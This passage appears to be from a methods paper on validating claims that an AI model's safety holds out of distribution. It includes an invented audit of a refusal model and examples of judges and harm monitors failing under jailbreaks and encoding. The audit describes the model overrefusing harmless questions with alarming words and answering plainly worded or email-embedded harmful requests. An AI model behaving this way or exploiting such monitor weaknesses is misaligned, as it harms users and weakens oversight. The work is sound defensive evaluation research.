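Several published protocols cover parts of this job. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and made eight recommendations for people who build them. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Construct Validity Protocol for measures computed from text embeddings, such as cosine distance as a measure of a paper's novelty. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (2026), Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues create controlled shifts for models that predict how road users will move. None of these researchers ask which wrong rule a shift could expose, so the procedure below adds that question.

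| Step | What the researcher does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | States the behavior, the system and the use that the claim covers | Bean and colleagues; Salaudeen and colleagues |
| 2. Mechanism | Lists wrong rules that training could have produced, and the test's exposure to each | Proposed here |
| 3. Manipulation check | Confirms that the shift changed what it was meant to change and little else | Experimental psychology |
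| 4. Crossed design | Varies the proxy with the content fixed, then the content with the proxy fixed | Experimental psychology; Li, Yu and colleagues for text |
| 5. Graded response | Checks whether more of the shift causes more failures | Proposed here |
| 6. Harmless shift | Includes a change that should have no effect | Adapted from Navarro and colleagues |
| 7. Reference model | Separates lost generalization from a harder test | Seegmiller and Preum |
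| 8. Other proxies | Tests agreement across different methods | Campbell and Fiske; Li, Yu and colleagues |
| 9. New shifts | Predicts failures on shifts that played no part in choosing the proxy | Proposed here |

### The claim and the rule that might be wrong

Bean and colleagues ask benchmark designers to define what they measure, say what they leave out and measure each component separately. They apply this to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its designers attribute the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. If a model did worse on reworded problems, a researcher who hadn't measured the two skills separately couldn't tell which one accounted for the drop.

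A claim about a system should also describe the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another unchanged. It argues that researchers should report the configuration they tested and limit their claims to that level.

The outcome needs the same care. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied scores computed from a model's internal activity to recognize harmful requests. They wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreaks and recorded which ones Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully. Their score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803, but its AUROC for separating the 27 successful jailbreaks from the 73 failures was 0.220, far worse than chance. A filter set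 to flag about 5% of harmless prompts blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and only 14.8% of the successful ones. There were few successes, and automated judges labeled them, but the pattern also appeared with other internal scores. A researcher who has validated a score as a measure of harmful intent therefore can't assume that it predicts harm.

With the claim settled, the researcher lists wrong rules that fit the training data and computes the test's exposure to each. A further check is whether the test catches a model known to follow the wrong rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends such a positive control for tests of dangerous capabilities. Let q₁ be the probability that the test fails a faulty model and q₀ the probability that it fails a sound one. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is faulty by

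(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a pass divides those odds by nine. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, a pass divides them by only 1.5, because the test fails nearly every model, sound or not. An attack's success rate on one model doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Finding out what the shift changed

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models to refuse harmful requests, starting with easier examples, then tested them on three benchmarks that they describe as out of distribution. To support that description, they trained a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from training prompts by their embeddings. Its AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, compared with 0.503 for telling apart two parts of the training data. The benchmark prompts clearly differ from the training prompts, but the difference is perhaps only in style.

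Kumar and colleagues' other check is more informative. They sorted prompts by type of harm and found that types with little training coverage made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. Their method lowered the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% for these types, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for well-covered types. The relative reductions are almost the same, at 75% and 73%, although Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the drop in percentage points is larger for the types with little coverage. The higher starting rate for those types might mean that ordinary training generalizes poorly to rare types of harm, or that those requests are harder to refuse. Training a reference model on more of those requests could show which explanation is right.

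A crossed design is stronger than a comparison of whole datasets. The researcher rewrites the same requests at several lengths, then changes what they ask for while keeping the length fixed. Any transformation should apply to both harmful and harmless prompts. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, in base64 or simple ciphers, their score's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, which looks like robustness to encoding. But a statistic that measured only the mix of characters reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded both classes, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which showed that it had been detecting the encoding.

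For embeddings, Li, Yu and colleagues propose counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites a text to remove the construct but keep its topic and style, and the measure becomes

Ĉ = f(original) − f(rewrite),

where f is the usual score. Suppose a prompt about an unattended overnight task has a distance of 0.60 from the training data, and a rewrite with the user present has a distance of 0.52. Only 0.08 of the distance then comes from the new situation. The rewrite may change other things too, and the paper's worked example doesn't use the technique, so its results need the same manipulation check as any other rewriting.

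If a change causes failures, a larger change should usually cause more. When failures increase steadily across several levels of change, a quirk of one test set is hard to accept as the explanation. But the prediction must be based on the suspected mechanism. A cue such as the Python instruction that made misalignment reappear in GPT-4o might work like a switch, with no effect below some level.

The opposite check uses a harmless shift. Navarro and colleagues divided their driving scenes at random and found that errors differed by less than 1% on average between the validation and test sets. The difference could be larger for rare events, and one model's collision rate fell by 7%. Under the three shifts they designed, the average error in a road user's final position rose by 11% to 21%, well above this background variation. A random split measures noise, but it can't show whether a proxy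 overreacts to harmless novelty. Testing that requires a change that scores high on the proxy but should not affect behavior, such as neutral padding.

### References, rival proxies and predictions

A drop in performance can mislead because a weak model has little to lose. When Navarro and colleagues tested on scenes with more safety risks, the final-position error of a crude predictor rose by 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 meters. The error of a much better one, Wayformer, rose by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 meters. They therefore compute a stability score that compares each model with the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split. For a single error measure, it is

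√( (e_ref,seen / e_seen) × (e_ref,unseen / e_unseen) ),

where e is the error, "seen" refers to scenes like those in training and "unseen" to the shifted ones. The full score averages this over several error measures, and 1 means no loss.

For Wayformer, the two ratios are 2.306 / 2.113 = 1.09 and 2.327 / 2.356 = 0.99, which gives a stability of 1.04. This is above 1 even though the shift increased the error, because removing the risky scenes made the seen ones easier. Someone making an alignment claim should therefore report the ratio for unseen data separately. The reference was also tested on ordinary scenes, so unlike Seegmiller and Preum's comparison, the ratio can't show whether the model generalized less well or the test was harder.

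The researcher also has to rule out simpler explanations for a proxy's success. The Construct Validity Protocol does this with two regressions. One predicts the proxy from nuisances such as topic, length and style. The other tests whether adding the proxy to these nuisances improves the prediction of an independent label. Li, Yu and colleagues applied the protocol to a measure of gratitude in short comments. Topic explained 78% of the variation in the measure, and length and style explained 2%. Adding the measure to the nuisances raised the AUROC for human labels of gratitude from 0.966 to 0.983. They treat a high share explained by topic as a warning sign, but the 78% is ambiguous because words like "thanks" affect the topic features and also express gratitude.

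For a shift proxy, regressions would test whether embedding distance predicts failures beyond what length, topic and difficulty predict. Such tests are rare. Li, Yu and colleagues coded 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text and found that 11 gave solid evidence of reliability, one showed agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out nuisance factors.

Agreement between proxies or tests can also come from a shared format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted similar rankings better (regression coefficient 0.275) than whether they shared a concept (0.138). When formats were divided only into those scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for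 concept fell to about zero. If three tests of robustness use the same judge model, their agreement is weak evidence, and human raters should score at least a sample of the replies.

Different test items do not guarantee different shifts. Navarro and colleagues consider their three shifts distinct partly because the test sets share only 1% to 9% of their scenes. But two random samples, each containing 15% of the scenes, would share about 8%, so chance would produce most of these overlaps. Comparing which models fail, and how, would be more informative.

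The most demanding test of a proxy is whether it predicts failures on new kinds of shift. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items secret, because repeated work on a popular benchmark favors methods that suit its items. Validating a proxy requires holding out whole kinds of shift, such as a new format or a new type of user. Li, Yu and colleagues also suggest a negative control, an outcome that the construct should not affect. If a proxy for alignment-relevant shift predicts arithmetic errors as well as it predicts alignment failures, it probably measures difficulty.

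### Three ways a score can fail

Most tests of alignment use a judge or monitor that gives each reply or prompt a score. A shift can affect that score as well as the model, and a change in the measured misbehavior rate may come from either. Luo and colleagues separate three ways in which a score can fail:

- **Ranking.** Harmful items no longer score higher than harmless ones.
- **Calibration.** The numbers no longer mean what they did, so items scored 0.9 are harmful much more or less than 90% of the time.
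- **Threshold transfer.** The old cutoff no longer gives good decisions.

The scores below are invented, and the cutoff is 0.5.

| Data | Two harmful replies | Two harmless replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 | All correct |
| Calibration lost | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | All correct, but a score of 0.6 now means certain harm |
| Calibration and threshold lost | 0.45, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.05 | Both harmful replies missed, though a cutoff of 0.3 would catch them |
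| Ranking lost | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.4 | No cutoff separates them |

The right repair depends on what failed. A small labeled sample from the new data may be enough to move a cutoff, and a larger one can support a new conversion from scores to probabilities. Neither repair can fix scores that no longer rank cases correctly, because neither changes their order.

When Luo and colleagues moved from familiar prompts to a collection of jailbreaks, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, and the calibration gap, the average difference between predicted and actual rates of harm, rose from 0.045 to 0.366. F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving the cutoff raised it to 0.664. Part of the problem was that the new data had a different proportion of harmful prompts. When the proportions were equal, a cutoff chosen on familiar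 data came within 0.006 of the best possible F1. Recalibration can also make calibration worse. A correction fitted to familiar data increased the calibration gap from 0.041 to 0.171 on prompts that had barely changed after being translated into another language and back.

Overall agreement with human raters is a poor check on a judge when misbehavior is rare. Kumar and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses. This is useful, but suppose only six of 200 responses are unsafe, and a judge misses three of them and makes no other errors. It would agree with people 98.5% of the time, but the misbehavior rate it measured would be half the rate found by human raters. Researchers should therefore report the share of unsafe responses the judge catches, separately for familiar and shifted data.

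### A worked audit

All numbers in this case are invented. A company trains a model on short chat messages to refuse harmful requests. It then tests the model on 500 harmful requests from a new dataset, each in a prompt of about 20,000 tokens. Its judge marks 5 replies (1%) as unsafe, compared with 2% for new short requests like those in training. The company announces that the model's refusals are robust out of distribution. The product is a public chat service that can also read users' email.

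The auditors check the outcome first. People read all 500 replies and find 15 unsafe ones, of which the judge flagged only 5. The judge still ranks unsafe replies above safe ones, but it gives long replies lower scores, so its cutoff is too high for them. With a lower cutoff, it flags 14 of the 15. The true rate of unsafe replies in the test is 3%, which is still low.

Next, the auditors look for a wrong rule that the model could have learned. Every harmful request in the training data uses alarming words such as "bomb" or "poison", so the model could have learned to refuse alarming language. Of the 500 test requests, 490 also use such words. The wrong rule and the intended one therefore disagree on only 2% of the test, an exposure of 0.02. As a positive control, the auditors train ten small models to follow the wrong rule and ten on a wider range of wordings. Nine models in each group pass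 the company's test. The failure rates q₁ and q₀ are both 0.1, so a pass does not change the odds that a model is faulty.

The auditors then write six versions of each request. Raters who don't know the study's purpose confirm that 480 of the reworded requests still ask for the same harmful help, and the auditors drop the other 20 from every version. The reference model starts from the same base model, and its training includes plainly worded requests.

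| Version | Length | Style | Wording | Unsafe replies | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | short | training | alarming | 2% | 2% |
| Padded | long | training | alarming | 3% | 3% |
| Restyled | short | new dataset | alarming | 2% | 2% |
| Padded and restyled | long | new dataset | alarming | 3% | 3% |
| Reworded | short | training | plain | 31% | 4% |
| Reworded and padded | long | training | plain | 32% | 5% |

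Length and source make almost no difference. Plain wording raises the failure rate by 29 points, 27 from lost generalization and 2 from a harder test. As the auditors replace more of the alarming words, the rate rises from 2% to 10%, 20% and then 31%. Replacing every name and place with unfamiliar ones moves the prompts further in embedding space than rewording does, but the rate stays at 2%. The model also refuses 35% of harmless questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen program, but only 1% of other harmless questions. A model that had wrongly learned to refuse based on alarming words would make both kinds of error.

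To compare proxies more widely, the auditors build 20 test sets that vary in length, source, topic and wording. The matrix gives the correlation of each proxy with three outcomes. The first two columns of numbers use how far the rate of unsafe replies exceeds the reference model's rate, and the last column is the negative control.

| Proxy | Unsafe replies, judge model | Unsafe replies, human raters | Errors on ordinary tasks |
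|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| How easily a classifier recognizes the source | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Share of requests in plain words | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Length mostly tracks the difficulty of ordinary tasks. The share of plainly worded requests tracks unsafe replies, regardless of who judges them, and hardly predicts other errors. With only 20 test sets, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.50 to 0.90, and the interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. The auditors therefore can't rule out that embedding distance has some value.

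They fit a line to these results. It predicts an unsafe rate of 2% plus 0.29 percentage points for each 1% of requests that are plainly worded. They then test the line on three new kinds of shift.

| New test set | In plain words | Predicted unsafe rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the style of a chemistry forum | 60% | 19% | 22% |
| Requests in Spanish | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Requests inside an email the model has to answer | 10% | 5% | 27% |

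The first two predictions are close, but the third is badly wrong. A reference model trained on similar emails gives unsafe replies only 4% of the time, so the task is not too hard. The auditors' list was missing a rule, which may be that the model applies its refusal training only to what the user types.

The company can still conclude that the model refuses about 97% of harmful requests in prompts of up to 20,000 tokens when the user types the requests and words them openly. This assumes that the dataset represents such requests, and the 95% interval for the failure rate is 1.7% to 4.9%. The data don't support a claim of robustness out of distribution, and the audit has found two failures that matter for this product.

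### What to report and how to word it

Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. Kaur's template adds exact counts and the unit they refer to. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses failed. A shorter template for a claim about shift could look like this:

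| Field | Entry for the refusal model |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Refuses harmful requests in a chat product that reads email |
| System | Model version, system prompt, tools and other safeguards |
| Shift | Prompts of 20,000 tokens, one new dataset |
| Wrong rules and exposure | Refuses only alarming language: 0.02 |
| Positive control | Test caught 1 of 10 faulty models and failed 1 of 10 sound ones |
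| Counts | 15 unsafe replies to 500 requests, one reply each |
| Check on the judge | Caught 5 of 15 unsafe replies at the old cutoff, 14 at the new one |
| Reference model | 3% unsafe on padded, restyled requests, the same as the model |
| Harmless shift | New names and places: no change |
| Failed predictions | Requests inside emails: 5% predicted, 27% observed |
| Steps skipped | Each one, with the reason |

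Versions of the same request are not independent trials. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 480 requests in six versions each and ρ = 0.5, the 2,880 prompts carry about as much information as 823 independent ones.

The wording of a claim should then match the evidence.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
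|---|---|
| A pass on one new dataset | "The model refused 97% of the requests in this test." |
| A representative sample of a defined use | "The model refuses about 97% of openly worded requests of this kind." |
| A pass on a test that catches a known fault | "We found little sign of this wrong rule, using a test that caught nine of ten models that had it." |
| Correct predictions on new kinds of shift | "This measure predicts failures across the kinds of shift we tested." |

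None of these rows supports the claim "robust out of distribution" without a list of shifts. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a pass as evidence about the tested domain that can't rule out different behavior elsewhere. Sample size limits the claim even within that domain. By Kaur's figures, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 independent prompts. If the rate is 0.1%, getting the chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

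### Objections

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce future ones, so any probability of failure in open-ended use rests on assumptions. Tests of plausible scenarios support narrower claims. The need for assumptions is a good reason not to publish a single failure rate for all future use, but a weaker objection to looking for wrong rules. The auditors could discover that plain wording breaks the model's refusals without knowing how many users would write that way, though they did have to think of testing it. After release, the company can sample real conversations to find situations missing from its list.

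Validation also costs money. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end processors to collect their results. They have released the data, so the designer of a new benchmark can run the benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings fairly cheaply. In the audit, reading 500 replies and counting alarming words required no training, and those steps alone showed that the company's test could not support its claim. The 20 test sets cost much more, but a company needs them only if it wants to use a proxy in place of direct tests. A company that claims only what it measured can skip most of the procedure.

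The objection that a published proxy becomes a target is harder to answer. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) measured how widely the effects of safety training spread through the activations of a small network trained to obey a safety constraint. Two versions of the network had nearly the same value, about 0.40. One still obeyed the constraint every time after the researchers removed 62.5% of its representation. The other, trained with a setting ten times as strong, obeyed only 10% of the time after they removed 31%. The paper concludes that the measure is useful for diagnosis but not as a training target.

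Secret test items and new kinds of shift in each round of testing help prevent companies from gaming an audit. But training on an audit's findings can also improve the model. If a company adds plainly worded harmful requests to its training data, the model can no longer fit that data by refusing only requests that use alarming language. The auditors then have to look for other wrong rules that the new training data still allow.
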